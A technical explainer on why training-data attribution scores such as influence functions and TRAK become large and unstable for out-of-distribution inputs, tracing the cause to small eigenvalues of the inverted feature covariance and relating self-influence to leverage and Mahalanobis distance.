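# Why training data attribution scores are unstable for out-of-distribution inputs

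## What is an attribution score, and which matrix does it invert?

Training a machine learning model adjusts its parameters until the loss, a measure of error on the training examples, is low. Training data attribution gives each training example a score that estimates how much it contributed to the model's output on a given input. Developers use these scores to look for mislabelled or harmful data, to decide how much to pay the people who supplied the data, and to find out why a model behaved unexpectedly.

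People often ask for attribution on unusual inputs, where training data are thin, because surprises often come from those inputs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, built such a case on purpose. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included only 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving three returns among four children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Attribution exposed the cause. For one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The learned coefficients did not expose it, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the indicator for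 being a child.

Those very large scores were correct, and they made the method useful. Whether large scores on unusual inputs can always be trusted depends on a matrix that the formula inverts.

### Reweighting one training example

The obvious way to measure an example's contribution is to delete it, retrain the model and see how the output changes. This requires one training run per example. The influence function uses calculus to estimate the change without these extra runs.

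Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z with parameters θ, R(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples, and θ̂ for the parameters that minimise R. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) and the best parameters move from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ. At a minimum the gradient, the vector of derivatives with respect to the parameters, is zero:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

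For small ε the shift Δ is small too, and a first-order expansion is enough. The term ∇R(θ̂) vanishes because θ̂ was already a minimum. What remains is HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. So

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Deleting z amounts to setting ε = −1/n. By the chain rule, deletion therefore changes an output f on a test input by approximately

(1/n) ∇f(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

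The gradient on the right measures how z pulls on the parameters, and the gradient on the left measures how sensitive the output is to a change in them. The inverse Hessian sits between the two gradients, and Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. A weak pull moves the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but very little where the loss curves steeply.

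The derivation requires a true minimum and an invertible H. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets both conditions, and the approximation works well there. On a handwritten-digit task with 55,000 training images, Koh and Liang found that the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes after deleting images and retraining.

### From the Hessian to the feature covariance

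Linear least squares shows what H is made of. The output is f = θᵀx and the loss is ½(θᵀx − y)². Differentiating once gives (θᵀx − y)x, the residual times the input. Differentiating again gives xxᵀ, in which neither the label nor the parameters appear. Averaged over the training set, the Hessian is

H = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

This is the feature covariance C, with the input x as the feature vector φ(z). It is "uncentred", since nobody has subtracted the mean.

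C measures how much the training features vary along each direction. An eigenvector e_k of C is a direction that C stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue μ_k is the stretch factor, so Ce_k = μ_k e_k. When e_k has length one, μ_k equals the average of (φ(zᵢ)ᵀe_k)² over the training examples, so it is larger for directions along which the data vary more. If an eigenvalue is zero, the data do not vary along that direction at all, and C has no inverse. Otherwise, inverting C keeps its eigenvectors and replaces each μ_k with 1/μ_k. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, and C is ill-conditioned when this ratio is large.

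Neural networks break the assumptions behind H because their loss is not convex and training usually stops before a minimum. The Hessian can therefore have zero or negative eigenvalues. The usual substitute is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs and drops the curvature of the network itself. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) explains that this matrix has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the outputs, and that it equals the Fisher information matrix for common losses such as cross-entropy.

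For a network with one output and squared loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix is C with the gradient ∇f(z) as the feature vector. With logistic loss, each term gets a weight p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so examples with p near 0 or 1 count for less. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) lists another substitute, the empirical Fisher matrix, which averages the outer products of loss gradients. All of these matrices measure how much some kind of training feature varies along each direction.

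Zero eigenvalues remain a problem. With one output per example, n examples can span at most n directions, so a network with more parameters than examples always has directions in which C is zero. The standard remedy is damping: add a positive number λ to every eigenvalue, which gives

Q = C + λI

Every eigenvalue of Q is at least λ, so the inverse exists. Statisticians call this technique ridge regularization. Bae and colleagues show that it amounts to penalizing the distance between the new parameters and the trained ones. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for a small convolutional network whose Hessian was not positive definite, and still got a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss. They measured the actual changes by retraining from the already trained parameters, which is an easier test than retraining from scratch.

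### TRAK's form of the score

*TRAK* (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel; Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) puts the score in a form that is convenient for studying its instability. It treats a trained network as if it were linear in its parameters, so the gradient ∇f(z) takes the place of the input x in regression. That gradient has one entry per parameter, which is far too many for a covariance matrix to be practical. TRAK therefore projects the gradient using a random matrix P with only k columns, which approximately preserves the inner products between gradients, and uses φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z) as the feature vector.

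The network now looks like a logistic regression with k inputs, and for logistic regression statisticians have had a one-step formula for the effect of deleting an example since 1981. Park and colleagues dropped a denominator and a weighting matrix from it after finding that neither made much difference. What is left is

φ(test)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ)

Here Φ stacks the training features as rows, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct label of zᵢ. Since ΦᵀΦ = nC, the inverted matrix is again the feature covariance, scaled by n. The full method also averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data, then shrinks all scores towards zero and sets those smallest in magnitude to zero.

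Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, write the core of this with damping and without the last factor:

influence score = φ(test)ᵀ Q⁻¹ φ(train)

(Park and colleagues use Q for something else, the diagonal matrix of the 1 − pᵢ terms.) When only the last layer of a network is treated as trainable and there is one output, the output gradient is the vector of activations entering that layer, so the same expression covers methods that work on activations.

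*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses TRAK's approximations one at a time, mainly for models with fewer parameters than training examples. Its bound on the error from treating the model as linear is of the same order as the influence itself, and projecting to far fewer dimensions than there are parameters can also cause large errors. TRAK's exact ranking of training examples can therefore differ a good deal from the true one, although examples with much larger influence still stand apart from those with little. The analysis assumes well-conditioned curvature matrices, which is reasonable for a first theory, but it doesn't cover the ill-conditioned case, where unusual inputs cause trouble.

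The mathematics was developed in statistics long before it was applied to deep networks. Frank Hampel's 1974 paper on the influence curve belongs to robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot badly distort. Dennis Cook's 1977 work dealt with finding influential observations in linear regression, and *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA* (Hoaglin and Welsch, 1978) described leverage, a closely related diagnostic. Their data sets were so small that exact answers were easy to compute; Koh and Liang mention a 1980 study by Cook and Sanford Weisberg with 24 observations and 10 variables. Koh and Liang applied the method to deep networks by approximating products with the inverse Hessian iteratively, without forming the matrix. Six years later, TRAK made the matrix small enough to invert directly.

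### Output gradients and loss gradients

The derivation above used an output gradient for the test input and a loss gradient for the training example. By the chain rule, a loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the output. For squared loss, this slope is the residual, f(z) − y. For TRAK's choice of output, it is 1 − p, up to sign, which gives the last factor in TRAK's formula.

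The multiplier depends on the label, and an input that arrives after deployment usually doesn't have one, unlike a training example. Park and colleagues worked with benchmark data, so they could assume labels for their test examples, and their output function for problems with many classes uses the correct label. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) instead computes the test loss at the label the model predicted.

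With this workaround, if a model is confident about a strange input, rightly or wrongly, its loss at its own predicted label is close to zero. The loss gradient is then also close to zero, which shrinks all the scores for that input. Output gradients aren't scaled down in this way, so the same input's scores could look inflated under one convention and unremarkable under the other.

The multiplier enters twice when an example is scored against itself. Koh and Liang used this self-score, with loss gradients, to find spam-filter emails whose labels they had flipped, and it worked better than checking the emails with the highest loss. A high self-score can come from a surprising label, surprising features, or both. An unlabelled test input can only have surprising features, so output gradients are the natural choice for testing whether it is unusual.

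### How large is a normal score?

To call a score inflated one needs a scale, and the simplest comes from scoring an example against itself:

self-influence = φ(z)ᵀ Q⁻¹ φ(z)

The definition works for test inputs as well as training examples. Without damping, self-influence divided by n is the classical leverage, which regression textbooks use to spot observations with unusual inputs. Leverage is also proportional to the variance of the fitted value.

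The average over the training set has a neat form. Averaging φ(zᵢ)ᵀQ⁻¹φ(zᵢ) gives the trace of Q⁻¹C, and in the eigenvector basis the trace is

Σ μ_k / (μ_k + λ)

This sum is the effective dimension. A direction with μ_k far above λ adds nearly one to it, a direction with μ_k far below λ adds almost nothing, and one with μ_k = λ adds a half. In *Fast Randomized Kernel Methods With Statistical Guarantees*, El Alaoui and Mahoney (2014), who defined the damped version of leverage, interpret the sum as an implicit number of parameters. If the effective dimension is 500, a typical training example has a self-influence of about 500, so a test input that scores 600 is not unusual. The identity holds only when the features in the score are the same ones used to compute C, so a score that mixes loss gradients with a covariance of output gradients needs its own baseline.

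Hoaglin and Welsch show that leverage lies between 0 and 1, so a training example's undamped self-influence cannot exceed n. This limit exists because each training example contributes to the matrix that is inverted to compute its score. Suppose only one example has a nonzero component, a, along some eigenvector. The eigenvalue there is a²/n, so that direction adds a² divided by a²/n, which is n, to the example's score, whatever the size of a.

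A test input contributes nothing to C, so its score has no such bound. If its component along the same eigenvector is b, its score in that direction is nb²/a², which grows without limit as b grows or as a shrinks. Damping caps the total score at ‖φ‖²/λ, which depends on the length of the feature vector and the choice of λ but not on n.

Hoaglin and Welsch fit the strength of ten wooden beams to three features: a constant, specific gravity and moisture content. With three features and ten beams, the average self-influence is 3 and the ceiling is 10. Their rule of thumb flags anything above twice the average, and one beam just exceeds that, at about 6.0, because it is dry for such a light beam. Suppose an eleventh beam, outside the data, had both the highest specific gravity in the set (0.604) and the highest moisture content (11.1). Neither value is new, but heavy beams in the data tend to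 be dry. The same matrix would give this beam a self-influence of about 13.7, higher than any training beam could reach.

If a large network has at least as many features as training examples, and no example's features are a linear combination of the others', then every training example has a leverage of exactly 1, so undamped leverage cannot be used to distinguish them. El Alaoui and Mahoney make this point about square matrices, for which they call the classical definition vacuous. In such a network, leverage differs between training examples only after damping or after projection to fewer dimensions than there are training examples.

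### Checking scores against retraining

Self-influence gives a scale for the scores but doesn't measure their accuracy. The common test of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK. For a random subset of the training data, the sum of the examples' attribution scores is the predicted output of a model trained on that subset alone. The test then compares this prediction with the output of a model actually trained on the subset.

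In their main experiments, Park and colleagues drew 100 random subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained five models on each. They averaged the five models' outputs to reduce noise from random initialization and data order. For each test example, they computed the Spearman rank correlation between the 100 predicted outputs and the 100 averaged actual outputs, then reported the mean over 2,000 validation examples. A perfect forecast of the order scores 1, and one unrelated to the actual order scores about 0. The procedure takes a lot of compute, and both training noise and the limited number of subsets distort the result. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) corrects for both distortions and makes the evaluation possible with much less compute.

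Recent values vary widely with the method. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reached about 0.5 in many settings by computing the damped inverse more accurately, and often about 0.6 after averaging over several models. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports 0.96 for a model learning arithmetic. Its method differentiates through the whole training run, with the initialization and data order fixed, and does not invert C.

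LDS is a limited test for unusual inputs because it measures only rank order, separately for each test input. Multiplying every score for an input by a thousand leaves its LDS unchanged, so an input can have a good LDS even if its scores are severely inflated. Park and colleagues also took their test examples from the ordinary validation set, and an average over those examples carries little information about rare inputs unlike any of them.

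## Why does a small eigenvalue make a score both large and sensitive?

The score uses the inverse of the feature covariance C, so it divides a test input's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue μ_k. When μ_k is small, even a modest component can produce very large scores, and slight changes to the training features along that direction can change those scores a great deal. An input can show either effect without the other.

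### The score as a sum over eigenvectors

Leave out damping for now, so that Q = C, and suppose every eigenvalue is positive. Write t_k for the component of the test features along the eigenvector e_k, and x_k for the component of a training example. Since C⁻¹ multiplies each component by 1/μ_k, the influence score is

φ(test)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(train) = Σ t_k x_k / μ_k

Li and colleagues use this form, with damping included in the eigenvalues, to explain why scores are fragile. The score multiplies any change in the features along the last eigenvector by one over the smallest eigenvalue.

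It helps to split μ_k into two square roots and write each term as

(t_k / √μ_k) · (x_k / √μ_k)

The eigenvalue μ_k is the average of x_k² over the training set, so √μ_k is the typical size of a training component along e_k. The factor x_k/√μ_k is therefore around 1 in size for a typical training example, however small the eigenvalue. So is t_k/√μ_k if the test input comes from the training distribution, because its component along a small-eigenvalue direction is small too. The term becomes large only when the test component is much larger than the training components along e_k. Dividing each component by √μ_k is called whitening, and self-influence is the squared length of the whitened test vector, Σ t_k²/μ_k.

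A training set with two features shows the effect. Its four examples are (1, 0.01), (1, −0.01), (−1, 0.01) and (−1, −0.01). The mean square is 1 for the first feature and 0.0001 for the second, and their products average to zero. So C = diag(1, 0.0001), which has a condition number of 10,000. This is low by neural network standards; Li and colleagues measured about 270,000 for the damped covariance of one image classifier.

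Compare two test inputs of equal length, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The input (1, 0) has a self-influence of 1²/1 = 1. For (0, 1) it is 1²/0.0001 = 10,000. Each training example has a self-influence of 2, which is also the number of features, as it should be for an undamped average. The influence scores differ just as sharply:

- The score of (1, 0) with the training example (1, 0.01) is 1.
- The score of (0, 1) with (1, 0.01) is 0.01/0.0001 = 100.
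- The score of (0, 1) with (1, −0.01) is −100.

For linear regression, these large scores reflect how weakly the training data constrain the prediction for (0, 1), and are not a numerical artefact. That prediction depends only on the second parameter. Increasing this parameter by 1 changes the prediction by 1, but it changes the predictions on the training set by only 0.01 in size, which raises the average loss by 0.00005. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) gives the general result that, where the loss is quadratic, an error ε in the parameters along e_k raises the objective by only ε²μ_k/2.

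### Mean squared influence equals self-influence

It isn't obvious why self-influence should say anything about an input's scores with training examples. The link is exact when there is no damping. Square the influence score of a test input with each training example and average over the training set:

(1/n) Σ (φ(test)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(zᵢ))² = φ(test)ᵀ C⁻¹ [(1/n) Σ φ(zᵢ)φ(zᵢ)ᵀ] C⁻¹ φ(test)

The bracket is C, so it cancels one of the two inverses and leaves φ(test)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(test), the self-influence. In the example, (0, 1) scores +100 or −100 with every training example, and the mean square is indeed 10,000.

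If a test input had no component along e_k, a displacement a in that direction therefore adds a²/μ_k to its self-influence but contributes only a/√μ_k to a typical influence score. A 10,000-fold increase in self-influence corresponds to a 100-fold increase in influence, so the two kinds of score need to be judged on different scales. With damping, mean squared influence no longer equals self-influence. Each direction's contribution to mean squared influence is its contribution to self-influence multiplied by μ_k/(μ_k + λ), so damped self-influence can be large while the scores with training examples stay small.

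The identity fixes the mean square of the scores but not how the scores are distributed across the training set. An eigenvalue of 0.0001 can arise because every example has a component of ±0.01, as above, or because one example in 10,000 has a component of 1 and the others have none. In the second case, with 10,000 training examples, (0, 1) scores 10,000 with the rare example and 0 with all the others, and the root mean square is again 100. The training set for Koh and Liang's hospital model was roughly like this, with four children among about 20,000 patients.

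The same algebra applies to the training example. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) developed *RelatIF* to stop a few outliers from ranking highest for every test input. They looked for the training example that would change the test loss most while keeping the expected squared change in loss over the training inputs below a limit. To find it, they divided each influence score by the square root of the training example's self-influence. On a small image classifier, the five highest-scoring training examples for each of 10,000 test inputs included 4,869 distinct examples in total before the division and about 26,430 after it.

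Dividing a test input's scores by the square root of the *test* input's self-influence would not change how it ranks the training examples, because the divisor is the same for all of them. Without damping, an influence score is the whitened length of the test input, times the whitened length of the training example, times the cosine of the angle between them. Increasing only the test input's length scales all its scores equally and preserves their order, so if an inflated input has an unreliable ranking, the angles must be the cause.

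### Large scores can be stable, and small ones unstable

Suppose retraining the network, or a little noise in the data, shifts the training example from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01), while C stays fixed. The table gives the scores of four test inputs with that example before and after the shift.

| Test input | Self-influence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (100, 0) | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
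| (0, 1) | 10,000 | 100 | −100 |
| (0, 0.01) | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The input (100, 0) is far outside the training data, and its scores are as large as those of (0, 1), but the shift does not change them. Even a shift of 0.02 along the first axis would change them by only 2 per cent. The input (0, 0.01) has ordinary scores, but the shift reverses their sign.

Shifting a training example by s along e_k changes its score by s·t_k/μ_k, while a typical score from that direction has size t_k/√μ_k. The ratio of the change to the typical score is s/√μ_k. The test input's position along e_k, t_k, therefore affects the size of the score, but the relative change from a given shift depends only on how widely the training data spread along e_k. For example, a shift of 0.02 is twice the spread along the second axis but only a fiftieth of the spread along the first.

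A score can be unstable without being inflated, but people worry about inflated scores in particular because unstable directions can account for most of their value. In a real model, the score is a sum over many directions, and for an ordinary test input each direction contributes a term of size around 1. With 500 directions, the terms typically add up to about √500, or 22. If noise scrambles the terms from the ten smallest eigenvalues, it affects a part of the score whose typical size is √10, or about 3, so most of the score is unchanged. If an input instead lies 100 times further along one of those ten directions than the training data usually do, that direction contributes a term of size around 100. This term is much larger than the rest of the score, and it is one of the terms that noise scrambles.

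A large score can also be stable when it comes from a rare example. If one example in 10,000 has a component of 1 along e_k and the rest have none, shifting that example by 0.02 changes its score with (0, 1) by about 2 per cent. This is probably why the children in the hospital data gave such clean results, because an indicator for being a child is either 0 or 1, and small noise doesn't change a 1 to a 0. The score is stable only under small shifts, since deleting the one rare example would reduce the eigenvalue to zero.

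In practice C changes along with the features. With four training examples, recomputing C after the shift gives it off-diagonal entries of −0.005, and the score of (0, 1) with the shifted example becomes −67 instead of −100. Its score with (−1, −0.01), which hasn't moved, goes from −100 to −200. The score of (1, 0) with (−1, −0.01) also doubles, from −1 to −2, so a small eigenvalue can make scores sensitive even for an input that has no component along its eigenvector. The effects of recomputing C shrink as the training set grows. With 1,000 copies of each point, moving one copy changes the score of (0, 1) with that copy from 100 to −99.95, and the scores with the other examples barely change.

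### Errors in the matrix enter twice

The last calculation was a case of something more general: an error in C changes scores even when both feature vectors are exactly right. Let dQ be a small error in Q. The product of Q and its inverse must remain the identity, so (dQ)Q⁻¹ + Q d(Q⁻¹) = 0, and therefore

d(Q⁻¹) = −Q⁻¹ (dQ) Q⁻¹

A small error dQ in Q changes the score by −φ(test)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (dQ) Q⁻¹ φ(train), which contains the inverse twice. If the error affects only the eigenvalue μ_k, the undamped score changes by −t_k x_k dμ_k/μ_k², so the effect of a fixed error is proportional to 1/μ_k².

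In the example, underestimating the first eigenvalue by 0.00005 changes the score of (1, 0) with (1, 0.01) from 1 to 1.00005. Underestimating the second eigenvalue by the same amount halves that eigenvalue and raises the score of (0, 1) with (1, 0.01) from 100 to 200. Overestimating it by 0.00005 lowers the score to 67. The average of 200 and 67 is 133, so eigenvalue errors that average to zero still increase the average size of the score. *Large Covariance Matrices* (2018), a work on galaxy surveys, derives this bias for whole matrices. If N is an error with mean zero, the inverse of C + N is C⁻¹ − C⁻¹NC⁻¹ + (C⁻¹N)²C⁻¹ plus smaller terms. The bias comes from the squared term, which does not average to zero as the middle term does.

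*Scaling Up Influence Functions* treats the error as random noise in the Hessian that favours no direction. For a given y = H⁻¹u, the variance of the computed y along e_k is then proportional to 1/μ_k². When u points along e_k, y already contains one factor of 1/μ_k, so the standard deviation grows as 1/μ_k², which agrees with the formula above.

Much depends on whether the noise is the same size in every direction. Random projection comes fairly close, because the error it introduces into inner products depends on the full lengths of the vectors. This error can outweigh the contribution of a direction where the components are tiny. For this reason, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, object to the usual justification of projection, because a guarantee about distances between gradients does not carry over to a score that inverts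 a matrix. They also point out that damping relaxes the requirement. When μ_k is far below λ, even a large relative error in μ_k barely changes 1/(μ_k + λ).

By contrast, if C is computed from a random subset of the training data and the features are Gaussian, the error in the estimated variance along a fixed direction is about √(2/n) times the variance itself, where n is now the number of examples in the subset. With 10,000 examples, the error is about 1.4 per cent of the variance along any fixed direction, including e_k. So despite the factor 1/μ_k², a small μ_k does not increase the relative error in 1/μ_k.

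Approximating the curvature matrix to save computation introduces another kind of error. K-FAC, a common approximation, builds each layer's block of the matrix from two small covariance matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. The block's eigenvalues are then products of the eigenvalues of these two matrices, which generally differ from the true mean squared gradients along the corresponding directions. EK-FAC uses the same eigenvectors as K-FAC but sets each eigenvalue to the mean squared gradient measured along that eigenvector. Since the two methods differ only in their eigenvalues, comparing them isolates the effect of wrong eigenvalues.

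*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) made this comparison on small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits, with about 5,000 retraining runs per setting to compute LDS. It started from the exact Hessian and added one approximation at a time. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC caused the largest share of the matrix error in six of the eight settings, up to 70 per cent. It also caused between 18 and 46 per cent of the total loss in LDS. Wrong eigenvalues therefore matter, but matrix error is a poor guide to how much. After only ten passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for less than 4 per cent of the matrix error but 72 per cent of the loss in LDS.

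Hong and colleagues discarded all eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude before inverting, so the very smallest ones could not inflate or destabilize the scores. This may explain why the exact Hessian gave the best attributions in their study, whereas *Scaling Up Influence Functions* had reported nearly the opposite. In that paper's test on a small image classifier with some wrong labels, scores built from only the leading eigenvalues found the mislabelled images better than scores from the exact Hessian. The paper suggested that this was because the exact Hessian had eigenvalues close to zero.

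The Hessian's near-zero eigenvalues can also be negative. As a positive eigenvalue approaches zero, its term in the score grows without limit, and the term's sign flips if the eigenvalue becomes negative. Adding a small positive damping λ doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reports an image model whose most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the damping was around 0.0001. The feature covariance avoids this problem because its eigenvalues are mean squares, which cannot be negative. Substituting it for the Hessian does little harm late in training. Hong and colleagues attributed only 5 per cent of the loss in LDS to the substitution after 1,000 training passes.

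### Why the smallest eigenvalues are the worst estimated

When there are far more examples than features, small eigenvalues are no harder to estimate than large ones if sampling error is proportional to the variance along any fixed direction. With fewer examples, this no longer holds, because the eigenvectors are estimated from the same data as the eigenvalues, so the directions are not fixed in advance.

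A direction with a small eigenvalue is a combination of features that nearly cancel on every training example. With many features and relatively few examples, some combinations nearly cancel by chance. The smallest sample eigenvalue comes from the combination that cancels most completely, so it is too small, and the largest is too large for the opposite reason. Suppose every true eigenvalue is 1 and there are twice as many examples as features, with both numbers large. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance then range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Their average is still 1, but inversion turns 0.09 into nearly 12 and 2.9 into about a third, and the average of the reciprocals is 2.

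For Gaussian features with mean zero there is an exact formula. With n examples and d features, the inverse of the sample covariance is, on average, the true inverse multiplied by

n / (n − d − 1)

Hartlap, Simon and Schneider (2006), in *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic*, brought this result to astronomers' attention. Astronomers were inverting noisy covariance matrices and getting error bars too small. With 1,000 examples, the factor is 1.11 for 100 features, 2.0 for 500, 10 for 900 and 111 for 990. At 999 features the average no longer exists, and above 1,000 the matrix has no inverse.

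The reciprocal of a diagonal entry of C⁻¹ is the mean square that remains in one feature after subtracting its best linear prediction from the other d − 1 features. A regression with d − 1 predictors also fits some of the noise in its n examples, so this remainder averages only (n − d + 1)/n of its true value. Taking the reciprocal therefore makes the diagonal entry too large and puts n − d + 1 in the denominator. Averaging reciprocals adds a further upward bias, the same effect that turned 200 and 67 into 133, and this changes the denominator to n − d − 1.

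The factor multiplies the whole matrix, so on average it inflates scores by the same proportion along every fixed direction. The absolute excess is largest where 1/μ_k is largest.

When C comes from the full training set, it is exactly the matrix that determines how a linear model would respond if someone deleted an example, so influence scores answer that question correctly. But comparing the scores of test inputs with those of training examples can still mislead. The undamped self-influence of training examples averages exactly d, because each of them helped to determine C. For a new input from the same Gaussian distribution, the average is d·n/(n − d − 1). With 500 features and 1,000 examples, training examples average 500 and new inputs about 1,002. A threshold set at one and a half times the training average would therefore flag most new inputs, even though they come from the training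 distribution.

Real features are not Gaussian, so the factor is only a guide to when this matters. Li and colleagues trained only the last layer of their classifier, which has 5,130 parameters, on 50,000 images. The formula would put the factor at 1.11 in that case, and at nearly 7 if there were only 6,000 images.

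## Do out-of-distribution inputs really land in the small-eigenvalue directions?

Besides the algebra, the usual explanation for inflated scores assumes that trained networks have many directions along which the training data barely vary, and that unusual inputs have large components along them. In Li and colleagues' version, an out-of-distribution input has features at right angles to the training features, and the smallest eigenvalues belong to those directions, so its self-influence is about the squared length of the perpendicular component divided by the smallest eigenvalue. The evidence that training data barely vary along many directions is strong, but whether unusual inputs have large components along those directions depends on the network, the layer and the input.

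### Measured spectra

Li and colleagues took a ResNet-18 image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs and retrained its last layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The eigenvalues of Q spanned five orders of magnitude, with a condition number of about 270,000. Damping adds the same amount to the largest and smallest eigenvalues, which lowers their ratio, so the undamped C is at least as ill-conditioned.

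The variance of activations is also uneven across directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, applied principal component analysis to the 512 last-layer activations of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. This method finds the eigenvectors of the centred covariance. The first nine components accounted for about 70 per cent of the variance and the other 503 for the rest, so each of the first nine had, on average, about 130 times the variance of each of the others.

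Hu and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of the empirical Fisher matrix for a logistic regression and a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, and for a small ResNet trained on two classes of photographs. Each model had 5,000 training examples, so at most 5,000 eigenvalues could be positive. The eigenvalues fell so fast that, at moderate damping, the effective dimension was far below 5,000.

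### Why so many directions are nearly empty

One cause of small eigenvalues is the shortage of examples described earlier, which guarantees zero eigenvalues whenever a network with one output has more parameters than training examples. But Li and colleagues had 50,000 images for 5,130 features, and Kamoi and Kobayashi's network had far more training images than last-layer activations, so the small eigenvalues in those cases must have another cause.

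Redundant units may be one reason out-of-distribution inputs land in small-eigenvalue directions. Suppose two units each have a mean square activation of 1 across the training set and their activations typically differ by only 0.01. The direction in which both rise together has an eigenvalue of about 2. The direction in which one rises and the other falls has an eigenvalue of 0.00005, so the condition number is 40,000. An input that sets one unit to 1 and the other to 0 has a self-influence of about 10,000 because the activations differ far more than they typically do in training, even though neither is unusual by itself.

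Softmax classifiers, which turn one score per class into probabilities, also have an exact redundancy, because adding the same vector to the weights of all ten classes changes every class's score by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. An output computed from the probabilities, such as TRAK's, therefore has no gradient along these directions. With 512 activations and a bias for each class, at least 513 of the 5,130 eigenvalues of C would be zero. If Li and colleagues used such an output, the smallest eigenvalue of Q is λ, and their condition number is roughly the largest eigenvalue divided by λ. Reducing λ tenfold would then raise the condition number almost tenfold, with no change in the network or the data.

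Training itself empties further directions. Late in training, a classifier's features for each class gather around the class mean, a pattern called neural collapse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) works out what this does to the spectrum by splitting the centred covariance into two parts:

Σ = Σ_between + Σ_within

Σ_between measures how far the class means lie from the overall mean, and Σ_within measures the scatter of examples around their own class mean. With K classes, Σ_between has at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, because the class means' deviations from the overall mean, weighted by class size, sum to zero. As Σ_within shrinks, nearly all the variance lies in those K − 1 directions. The uncentred C also includes the overall mean, which adds at most one more direction. With ten classes and 512 activations, at least 502 directions therefore contain only within-class scatter. Longer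 training can raise an unusual input's self-influence even if its features stay the same, because the eigenvalues in the denominator keep falling.

Gradients follow a similar pattern. *GradPCA* (2025) approximates their covariance with a low-rank matrix built from the mean gradient of each class. It proves that an input meeting a certain condition must be out-of-distribution if the true covariance has rank K and the estimate is close to it. An input that doesn't meet the condition may still be out-of-distribution.

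### Evidence from Mahalanobis distance

Researchers who build detectors for out-of-distribution inputs have spent years measuring a close relative of self-influence. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an activation vector x from the training mean m is

(x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

where Σ is the centred covariance of the activations. Now take the score of a single class as the output and treat only the last layer as trainable. If that layer has a bias, the feature vector φ is x with a 1 appended. Inverting C block by block gives, without damping,

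self-influence = 1 + (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

Results about this distance therefore also apply to last-layer self-influence, but they apply less directly to gradients of the whole network. Most detectors also use a variant that Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, which measures the distance to the nearest class mean and replaces Σ with Σ_within.

Papers on detection usually report one of two measures. The AUROC is the probability that a random out-of-distribution input scores higher than a random familiar one, so random guessing gives 50 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95 per cent.

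Kamoi and Kobayashi wanted to know why Lee's method works so well when its assumption, that every class has the same covariance, is implausible. They fed their CIFAR-10 network photographs of house numbers from the SVHN data set. The house-number features had a larger standard deviation than the features of CIFAR-10 images, even along principal components with very little variance. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier, showed the same pattern.

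These minor components are nearly useless for classification. A logistic regression on the first nine components reached 94.1 per cent accuracy, the same as on all 512. On components 10 to 512 it reached 20.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Kamoi and Kobayashi called their choice of nine arbitrary, but it fits neural collapse, since ten class means can differ along at most nine directions.

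The ranking was reversed for detection. With class means subtracted, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 88.1 per cent on the first nine components, 94.1 on the remaining 503, and 93.9 on all of them. Euclidean distance, which gives minor components no extra weight, had 89.3. The Mahalanobis distance with a single overall mean, which corresponds to self-influence, also reached 93.9, so detection did not require class labels.

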